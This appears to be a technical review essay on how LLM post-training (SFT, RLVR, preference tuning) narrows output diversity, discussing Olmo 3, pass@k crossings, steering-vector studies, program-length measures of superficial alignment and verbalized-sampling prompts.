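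### Two teachers as founders

A population started by only a few plants loses alleles, which geneticists call a founder effect. Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, look like founders. Its SFT examples contain only the kinds of answer those two models gave, and Think moves toward those kinds on every sort of task. It loses variety across all 15 collections, which resembles the genome-wide loss from a bottleneck more than the local loss around a selected gene. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrow two-teacher data, but the comparison with founders is an interpretation that their experiment did not test.

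Unlike a founding plant, a teacher can give many different answers to one prompt. Both teachers had already gone through post-training, so training on their answers is more like sowing a field with seed from two varieties that had already lost diversity. Sowing more of that seed would do no harm, but training on more examples from the same teachers can. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that semantic diversity fell as the number of SFT examples grew, and that models which fitted those examples more closely gave less varied answers.

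The Instruct line cannot show whether the number of teachers matters, because its data differ from Think's in other ways. For example, they leave out written reasoning and add examples of calling outside software. The three sources Karouzos and colleagues name are also all OpenAI models, so they may be less varied than their number suggests.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, ran a more controlled test. They kept the number of SFT examples fixed, varied the number of teachers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model. For a base model with 4 billion weights, using 12 teachers instead of one raised the share of new puzzles solved within 64 attempts by about 18 percentage points.

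However, variety from a single teacher also helped. Zhang and colleagues had one model write all the candidate solutions, then selected either solutions that took different approaches or solutions that took similar ones. The varied selection raised the share of mathematics problems solved within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 points. In a separate test on Olmo 3, varied puzzle solutions gave a 16.9-point advantage on kinds of puzzle missing from SFT. These results fit the idea of effective population size, in which the number of founders matters less than how much variation they bring. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhang and colleagues counted solved problems and did not measure the diversity of answers.

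### What Instruct training brought back

Instruct's SFT stage starts from a model that has already lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity. This stage recovers 40% of the loss in the median collection. Recovery, calculated from the published scores, is 89% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 85% on algebra. It is only 13% on PRISM, which covers contested opinions, and 12% on stories, the two areas where variety matters most. On WildBench, which collects difficult requests from real users, the loss grows by 18%.

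Some of the recovered variety in mathematics consists of errors. Accuracy on GSM8K drops from 92% at Think's SFT checkpoint to 73% at Instruct's. But correct answers also become more varied. Among correct geometry solutions, semantic diversity is 0.145 for the base model, 0.080 after Think's SFT and 0.140 after Instruct's.

This could be the base model's variety coming back. Think's SFT may have made the base model's alternatives rare without removing them, and they may have become common again once training stopped favoring the two teachers' answers. The model could also have learned new variety from the range of answers in the Instruct examples, even if none of the base model's alternatives were left. Both processes increase the average distance between answers, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

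Geneticists face the same question when a crop's diversity rises after a cross, and can answer it by checking whether the DNA sequences match the ancestor's. An equivalent test for Olmo 3 would sort answers into kinds and look for those that the base model gave, Think's SFT checkpoint did not, and the Instruct examples do not contain. If these reappeared after Instruct's SFT, that would be strong evidence of suppression. Karouzos and colleagues measured distances without identifying the kinds of answer, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. They also had no model that went through Instruct's SFT directly from the base model, which would have shown whether training through Think first caused a lasting loss.

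### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is desirable. To separate it from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six collections with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. They count the loss that also appears among correct answers as real narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

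They report that real narrowing accounts for 83.4% of the drop on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP (short Python exercises) and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Dividing their published average drops for Think gives higher shares, about 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the share is larger on IFEval than on MBPP in both calculations. The two measurements also cover different prompts, because diversity among correct answers requires at least two of them, and the base model often fails to produce two on harder problems.

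No such split exists for stories or opinions, where the base model's answers may vary partly because some of them are poor. Qiu and colleagues found that base models tend to be unstable when answering questions directly, so they gave the models three examples first and used the results only as a reference. The strong preference for Think's stories over the base model's suggests that some of the lost variety was bad writing. How much is unknown, and many readers would regret losing the rest.

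The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and choosing the most frequent one. Voting works only if the answers do not all repeat the same mistake. With 16 answers on GSM8K, it adds 24 points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's, partly because Think starts at 93% and has little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared two models that both got about 49% of algebra problems right on the first attempt. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained seven.

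All the models solve between 94% and 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). The base model could already solve nearly all these problems, and post-training mainly made it more reliable. But pass@16 requires only one correct answer per problem, so a model that had lost four of its five methods for a problem could score as well as one that had kept all five.

### Is the loss in the weights?

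Think writes its reasoning before answering, and this format might itself make the answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block, which made Think answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changing how the model is used is not enough to fix it.

For most collections, the scores support the first part of that claim. When Think answers without written reasoning, its semantic diversity rises only from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM. Summaries are a clear exception. The last two columns of the table show how often a judging model preferred Think's summary to a reference summary.

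| Collection | Base diversity | Think diversity | Think diversity, reasoning off | Think preferred | Think preferred, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (online posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Diversity roughly doubles in all three collections, and on TL;DR it nearly returns to the base model's level. The summaries also get worse, so some of the added variety may be worthless. Still, the same weights produced both sets of summaries, so the weights alone do not determine how varied the answers are.

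Removing the reasoning is only one of many possible changes. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, make answers more alike, even when sampling is more random. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute another study's conclusion that developers need to change training to restore variety, and report that prompting reliably raises measured diversity.

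The sampling settings in the Olmo 3 study can also hide alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, so likely tokens become even more likely. At each step, they also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together reached 95% probability. Suppose that a story turns on a single token, and that the model gives a happy turn 90% and a sad one 10%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the happy turn rises to 97.5% and the sad one falls to 2.5%. The happy turn alone then exceeds the 95% cutoff, so the sad turn never appears in the samples, even though the weights give it a 10% chance.

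The base model had the same settings, so they alone do not explain its lead. They lowered its semantic diversity by only 11% compared with its recommended settings. But under these settings, the absence of a kind of answer from the samples is very weak evidence that it is absent from the weights. Even without a cutoff, a kind of answer with a 5% probability would be missing from a set of 16 answers about 44% of the time. With 500 prompts, each model produces 8,000 answers, which is enough to find much rarer kinds across all the prompts, but only if someone sorts the answers into kinds.

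"In the weights" can therefore mean two things. The first is that post-training changed the weights, and the new weights give narrower answers to these prompts under these settings. The study shows this convincingly for most of its collections. The second is that the weights no longer contain the missing alternatives, which does not follow from the first.

A model's output can change while information inside it remains. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed one Olmo 3 RL-Zero run on code for 2,400 training steps. The model's accuracy in a recall test fell from 59% to 51%. Over the same period, a probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity, showed no trend in accuracy. This result concerns information in the prompt rather than alternatives learned in pretraining, and the lack of a trend does not prove that nothing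 was lost. But it shows why worse or narrower output is not enough to establish erasure. To establish it, researchers would have to measure how quickly Think relearns the missing kinds of answer, which Karouzos and colleagues did not do.

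## Reasoning models: do they lose solutions the base model could find?

Olmo 3's base model and its assistants solved almost the same share of easy school math problems within 16 attempts, so post-training did not seem to leave the assistants unable to solve problems the base model could. But on harder problems, and with hundreds of attempts, a base model often solves more than the model that RLVR makes from it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported this pattern and concluded that RLVR makes a base model's correct solutions more frequent without teaching it new ones. Other researchers have since disputed both the measurement and the conclusion.

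### Why the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other developers had trained by RLVR, without SFT. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They also tested programming and problems that include images, where RLVR usually starts from a model that has already had some post-training. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

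To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k of these answers includes a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 answers, two of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, with p set to the observed success rate of 2/16, gives 41%. On average, this formula underestimates pass@k. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

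Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get at each problem. Suppose a test has ten problems. A reliable model solves five of them 90% of the time and never solves the other five. A broad model can solve all ten, but each only 10% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Reliable model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 34% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
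| 16 | 50% | 81% |
| 64 | 50% | 99.9% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing on all their math benchmarks. The RLVR models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math and science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

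The same study contains exceptions to this pattern. When Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six different RLVR algorithms, all six versions solved more of MATH500 within 256 attempts than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%). In one group of programming problems, the RLVR model solved a problem that its starting model had missed.

A crossing also doesn't prove that a solution is gone. If the reliable model in the example solved the other five problems 0.1% of the time, its score at 64 attempts would rise only from 50% to 53%. The RLVR model may also still be able to solve the four AIME problems it missed, but only rarely. Sampling settings can hide rare solutions too, so Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. According to the reweighting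 formula, a small KL penalty should protect variety, but adding one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

They also checked how probable the RLVR model's answers were under the base model, to find out whether RLVR had produced new solutions. Those answers were about as probable as the ones the base model tended to write. This supports their view that the solutions were already in the base model, but the check covered only two problems.

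### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right number at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model guesses better than that, so some of its successes when it gets many attempts may come from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and propose a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The formula is the same, except that c is the number of correct answers with sound and complete reasoning. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example has such reasoning, the score at four attempts falls from 45% to 25%.

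A smaller language model judged the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B and an RLVR model made from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

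Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the RLVR model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test, and on a version of AIME 2024 that excluded problems whose answers a model could guess.

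Guessing therefore explains part of the base models' success on AIME, but probably not all of the crossings. The two studies used different models, and the hand checks covered few problems. The automatic judge can also make mistakes. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, and the gap remained even when they accepted only solutions that passed every time. Repeated runs would not remove a consistent bias against terse reasoning, however, and such a bias could favor the RLVR model.

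Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and half use faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts get more than that on average and faulty ones less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails where faulty reasoning reaches the right answer just as often. Even late in training, a substantial share of correct answers to easy questions came from reasoning that contained flaws.

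Like pass@k, CoT-Pass@K does not measure whether a model has kept its range of methods. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped solutions to 50 training problems by the structure of their reasoning and found that RLVR narrows them to a small set of rigid patterns. A model could therefore reason better than its base model and still have lost most of its alternative proofs.

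### What longer training does

In the RLVR run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 on new competition problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The base model had scored 69.1% on pass@256. If RLVR could discover new solutions given enough time, longer training should have raised pass@k at large k.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an even worse tradeoff in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes over the same problems. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

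One proposed explanation is the small number of attempts during training, often eight per problem. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already samples most. A problem with a 2% success rate produces no correct answer in eight attempts about 85% of the time. Training has no success to reinforce in those cases, while updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. Early farmers faced a similar limit, since they could save seed only from plants that had grown.

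Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that RLVR adds solutions, but that the overall decline hides them. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training used only negative feedback, which made the sampled wrong answers less likely. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30. The loss of rare solutions therefore depends partly on which problems developers keep training on.

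Chance alone can make a problem look newly solved. A problem with a 0.3% success rate has about a 54% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, so if two identical models each made 256 attempts, only one of them would solve it roughly half the time. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR on a small model gained 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%, averaged over five benchmarks. Some of these gains and losses may be noise.

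Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked such gains more closely in 20 released RLVR models. On each of four math and physics sets, the share of problems that only the RLVR model solved exceeded the share that only its starting model solved by at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the RLVR model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after further sampling and a reading of the solutions. The models included ProRL v2, which had undergone prolonged training, a method that other researchers had reported expands what a model can solve. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps correlated only weakly with solving new problems (a rank correlation of 0.13). But all 20 started from models already trained on another model's reasoning, so the comparison does not show what long RLVR adds to a plain base model.

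Smaller tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with its single most likely answer but its RLVR version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RLVR on a 14-billion-weight model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

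These results support the weaker claim that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more reliable, adds a few new ones, and often makes some rare ones rarer. None of the models has more than 32 billion weights, so much larger models with longer and more varied training could behave differently.

### What training adds

RLVR can nearly double a model's accuracy while changing few of its token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a 4-billion-weight base model alongside its RLVR version on 120 AIME problems. They sampled from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and there they used the RLVR model's token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model, but pass@1 rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first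 word, raised pass@1 to 13.2% on its own.

This mixture also kept more variety. Within 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RLVR model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be chance. A model can therefore get much of RLVR's accuracy gain while losing less variety, although running two models takes a lot of compute.

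Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether base models already have the reasoning steps that trained models use. They recorded a trained model's internal activity as it wrote and used a small network to group its sentences into five to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they searched for a steering vector in the base model, a list of numbers that makes the model take that step when added to its internal activity.

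The base model then wrote the answers, with its weights unchanged, while the trained model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed on the next token, the trained model's activity determined which vector to add. With this help, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% its RLVR version scored. A version trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 97.6%, but the base model reached only 78.4% with vectors for that version.

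Averaged over three benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four RLVR models, but only 11% for the five models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. One of those five, QwQ-32B, had SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and without it the average is about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning adds or changes steps.

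In control experiments, random vectors lowered accuracy below the unsteered base model's, so the improvement probably depended on the specific vectors used. But the trained model chose when to steer, and the researchers had fitted the vectors to its tokens, so the base model did not reason well unaided. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that poorly fitted vectors could explain part of the low figure for SFT. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that replacing about 8% of a base model's tokens recovered most of a reasoning model's accuracy. The replacements came from a much larger model, so this result is weaker evidence of what the base model could already do.

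The contrast with SFT agrees with another result from Yue and colleagues. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outscored its base model at every number of attempts they tested, as we would expect if it had learned new methods from DeepSeek-R1. Such training can still make a model's answers to each problem more alike, as it did with Olmo 3 Think.

Reinforcement learning can also make a suppressed alternative common. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that it helped models recall facts. The trained models had a large advantage when given up to 64 attempts, but a smaller one at 256. Before training, the models could already produce many of the same facts, but only rarely. Like the steering study, this result shows what a model had before reinforcement learning. Finding out what RLVR removed would require the reverse experiment, in which the trained model is steered toward solutions that only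 the base model still gives.

### Measuring access by program length

The idea that post-training mostly brings out what a model already has predates this dispute. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style of answer to use. As evidence, they turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. Critics replied that many skills keep improving with far more training. The two sides were hard to compare because Zhou and colleagues had not defined "knowledge" or specified how little training counts as superficial.

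Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a length in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program's length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or small set of extra weights it contains, but not the pretrained model or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

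Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the best score at each length. Any program that reaches the target gives an upper limit on the shortest length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo 3 base model's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without a program, the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

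They then compared models before and after post-training. The sizes in the table are roughly where longer programs stopped improving the score.

| Model and task | Program size before post-training | Program size after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), GSM8K | 6.2 GB | about 1.25 kB |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion weights), GSM8K | 0.6 MB | about 1.25 kB |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion weights), IFEval | 3.1 MB | about 1.25 kB |

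Post-training also raised the best scores, but its larger effect was that the models needed very little added information to reach good scores. The drop in information needed may be partly because the post-training data for both models included the training sets of both tasks. Pretraining was still essential, since with random weights instead of pretrained ones, the best program for Olmo 3 reached only 1.1% on GSM8K.

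The same measure could show how hard it is to recover a lost alternative. Suppose the task is to write stories for prompts that don't mention the ending, and the target is 30% sad endings, the base model's rate in the earlier example. Suppose also that a 500-byte program is enough for the assistant, while a comparable model that never learned to write sad endings needs 500 kilobytes. As when counting training examples, this gap would mean that sad endings were only suppressed, while equal lengths would mean they were erased. The score would also have to include the quality of the stories, because otherwise a program could reach the target by adding a death to the last line.

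Measuring program length would help account for prompts that supply the answer. A prompt containing a whole sad story counts at its full length, whereas a short phrase adds a few bytes and works only if the weights provide the rest. The measure is better at proving suppression than erasure, because one short program that works is enough to show that an alternative is still accessible, but a failed search may only mean that nobody has found the right program. Like the relearning test, it also needs a comparison model. A model with random weights would be a poor choice because it has learned neither English nor how to write sad endings.

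Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not run this test. They measured skills that post-training is meant to improve, such as mathematics and following instructions, so their results do not show whether the alternatives it makes rare become harder to reach.

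## Verbalized sampling: asking a tuned model for its range of answers

If a prompt brings back a missing answer without describing it, that is good evidence that post-training suppressed the answer rather than erased it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose such a prompt in *Verbalized Sampling*. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They report that this change of prompt undoes much of the loss of variety, whereas the Olmo 3 study concluded that changing how people use a model is not enough to undo it.

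### Three ways to ask

With a direct prompt, the user asks for one joke and repeats the request in separate conversations to get more. With a list prompt, the user asks for five jokes in one reply. Verbalized sampling adds an instruction to write a probability next to each joke. The ready-made version also instructs the model to sample at random, either from all possible answers or only from those with a probability below 10%. The method needs no training or access to the weights, so it also works on commercial assistants whose base models are unpublished.

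The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text. They are separate from the probabilities it computes for each token, and the two sets may not match.

One example uses a prompt for stories that begin "Without a goodbye,". Three stories from direct prompts all open with a woman named Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses during a song.

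### How a taste for familiar text narrows answers

According to the reweighting formula, reward training keeps equally good answers in the same ratio as in the base model. It therefore cannot explain why one good story would crowd out the others, unless the reward favors that story for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reason is familiarity. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. If raters do the same, the reward for an answer has two parts:

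r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, the base model's log-probability stands for its familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r_true(y)/λ) · exp((α/λ) · log π_base(y))

The last factor equals π_base(y) raised to the power α/λ, so

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ

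Equally good answers have the same quality factor, so it cancels when we compare their probabilities, leaving only π_base^γ. Without a bias, γ is 1 and the ratios between these answers are the same as in the base model. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which makes common answers more likely at the expense of rare ones. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but it works on one token at a time.

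To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, which gave 6,874 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the difference in average log-probability per token under a base model, then measured how strongly this difference predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

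Suppose a user asks for the color of a dragon, and the base model answers "red" 50% of the time, "green" 30% and "black" 20%. All three answers are equally good, and each is a single token. With α = 0.57 and λ = 0.1, γ is 6.7.

| Answer | Base share | Base share to the power 6.7 | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 0.00962 | about 97% |
| Green | 30% | 0.00031 | about 3% |
| Black | 20% | 0.00002 | about 0.2% |

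A color that the base model gave one time in five would now have about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 16 answers.

These percentages do not apply to stories, because the estimate of α uses the average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two match only for one-token answers. For longer texts, the effect depends on the average familiarity of the wording. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in familiarity raised the odds of a better rating by a factor of 1.42. With λ = 0.1, training would multiply the advantage of a story that was one standard deviation more familiar by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. This effect is strong, but the most common kind of story does not necessarily have the most familiar sentences.

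The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality. The pairs are matched on correctness but not on clarity, and clear, grammatical prose is more probable and more helpful. In four other collections of preferences, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of these collections, so human psychology cannot be the direct cause there.

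### How much variety comes back

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt. With verbalized sampling, the model gave these in six replies of five answers each. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompts, measured by the distance between embeddings. The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large for larger models as for smaller ones. The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but a version in which the model reasons first improved quality in larger models.

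The researchers also tracked the diversity of poems through the training of the 70-billion-weight version of Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30% throughout, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered about 56% of the diversity lost with direct prompts.

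The same figures suggest that familiarity bias is not the main cause of the loss in this model. Of the 34.6 points lost with direct prompts, 24.6 had been lost by the end of SFT, before preference training began. Raters' tastes could still have influenced the SFT examples, but the derivation doesn't cover that.

Like the Olmo 3 score, this score is an average over pairs, so it can hide repetition. If a model returned the same five poems in all six replies, it would still score 83% as high as a model that returned 30 different poems, assuming any two different poems are equally far apart.

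A plain list has the same advantage, so comparing it with verbalized sampling shows more clearly what the probabilities add. For each task, thirty people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for 93% of the improvement, and adding probabilities changes little. For stories, almost all the improvement comes from adding the probabilities. Raters agreed closely on stories and jokes but only moderately on poems.

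In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as they could, without probabilities. Requesting all the answers in one prompt produced a more diverse set than requesting one or two at a time. This supports asking for many answers together, whether or not the model also writes probabilities, but it does not show whether the probabilities themselves help.

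Liu and colleagues also avoided the problem with averaging over pairs. They used a classifier to count answers with different meanings, added up the quality scores of those answers, and divided by the highest possible total. On prompts from real users, the best single model had only one billion weights. It gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50 but scored 23.8%, mainly because the answers were poor. Choosing the best of the 18 models for each prompt would have raised the score to 33.0%.

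### Restoring a range or describing one

Zhang and colleagues argue for asking for probabilities as well as answers by imagining a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. It always answers "red" when asked for one dragon color, and always returns red, green and black when asked for a list. Picking from that list at random gives each color a third of the time. If the reply also gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the user can draw colors in those proportions and recover the base model's distribution. This shows that a single reply can contain the whole distribution, but not that a model will write the correct numbers.

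To check the probabilities a model states, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. They averaged the results of ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence between the two was 0.12. With natural logarithms, that is the divergence of a coin that lands heads 74% of the time from a fair coin. Direct prompts kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

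The match may mean that the prompt gave access to probabilities that the model learned in pretraining and that post-training had hidden. Or the model may have estimated the figures from what it knows about the states, as a person could guess from a table of populations that people write about California more often than Wyoming. If the model estimated them, it could describe the pretraining distribution even if post-training had permanently changed how often it names each state. The test also did not include the base model's own answers, and RedPajama is only a stand-in for them.

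A better test would use a preference that no text describes, such as a base model's habit of giving lighthouse keepers a particular name. If the post-trained model also stated a high probability for that name, the figure would probably come from the base model's distribution rather than from general knowledge. Researchers could run this test on Tülu 3, whose base model is public.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each answer appeared and ignored the stated probabilities. They asked 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each and collected 100 answers per question, 20 per reply. Verbalized sampling covered more of the correct answers than plain lists did and came closer to the frequencies in RedPajama, while nearly all its answers remained correct. But if the 20 answers in each reply all differ, no answer can make up more than 5% of the total, so the counts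 cannot match a distribution in which one answer is much more common than that.

The question of erasure depends less on whether a model restores the frequencies or estimates them. A model that writes a good story about the last star from a prompt that doesn't mention stars has kept most of what it needs to write such stories. Verbalized sampling is therefore good evidence that the kinds of answer it produces were only suppressed. It is much weaker evidence that the base model's proportions survive, and it provides no evidence about the kinds of answer that still don't appear.

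### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature, a seemingly simpler method, works poorly for reaching any rare answers still in the model. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found two reasons. Models do not reliably rank tokens that lead to valid answers above tokens that lead to nonsense. Also, a few valid tokens have most of the probability, while the rest are scattered among a very large number of invalid ones, so much of the probability that a higher temperature takes from the leading tokens goes to invalid ones.

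To measure how well a model ranks valid tokens above invalid ones in a story, they took possible next tokens one at a time, let the model finish the text with its most likely continuation, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. In one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B, some valid tokens ranked tens of thousands of places down, so any cutoff would either drop valid tokens or let in invalid ones. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better.

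Small losses at each step compound over the length of a text. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the valid texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every method that keeps only the top-ranked tokens.

With a list prompt, by contrast, each new answer follows the earlier ones in the same reply, and that context can make a different answer likely without a change in temperature. This fits another result from Zhang and colleagues, who tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on two models and found that verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than direct or list prompts. However, the problems Banayeeanzade and colleagues found concern token probabilities, so their study does not show whether the probabilities a model writes in its replies are accurate.

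### Several views in one answer

Post-trained models sometimes put a range of alternatives into one answer without a special prompt. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to manage time better. On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's, and the word overlap between repeated answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

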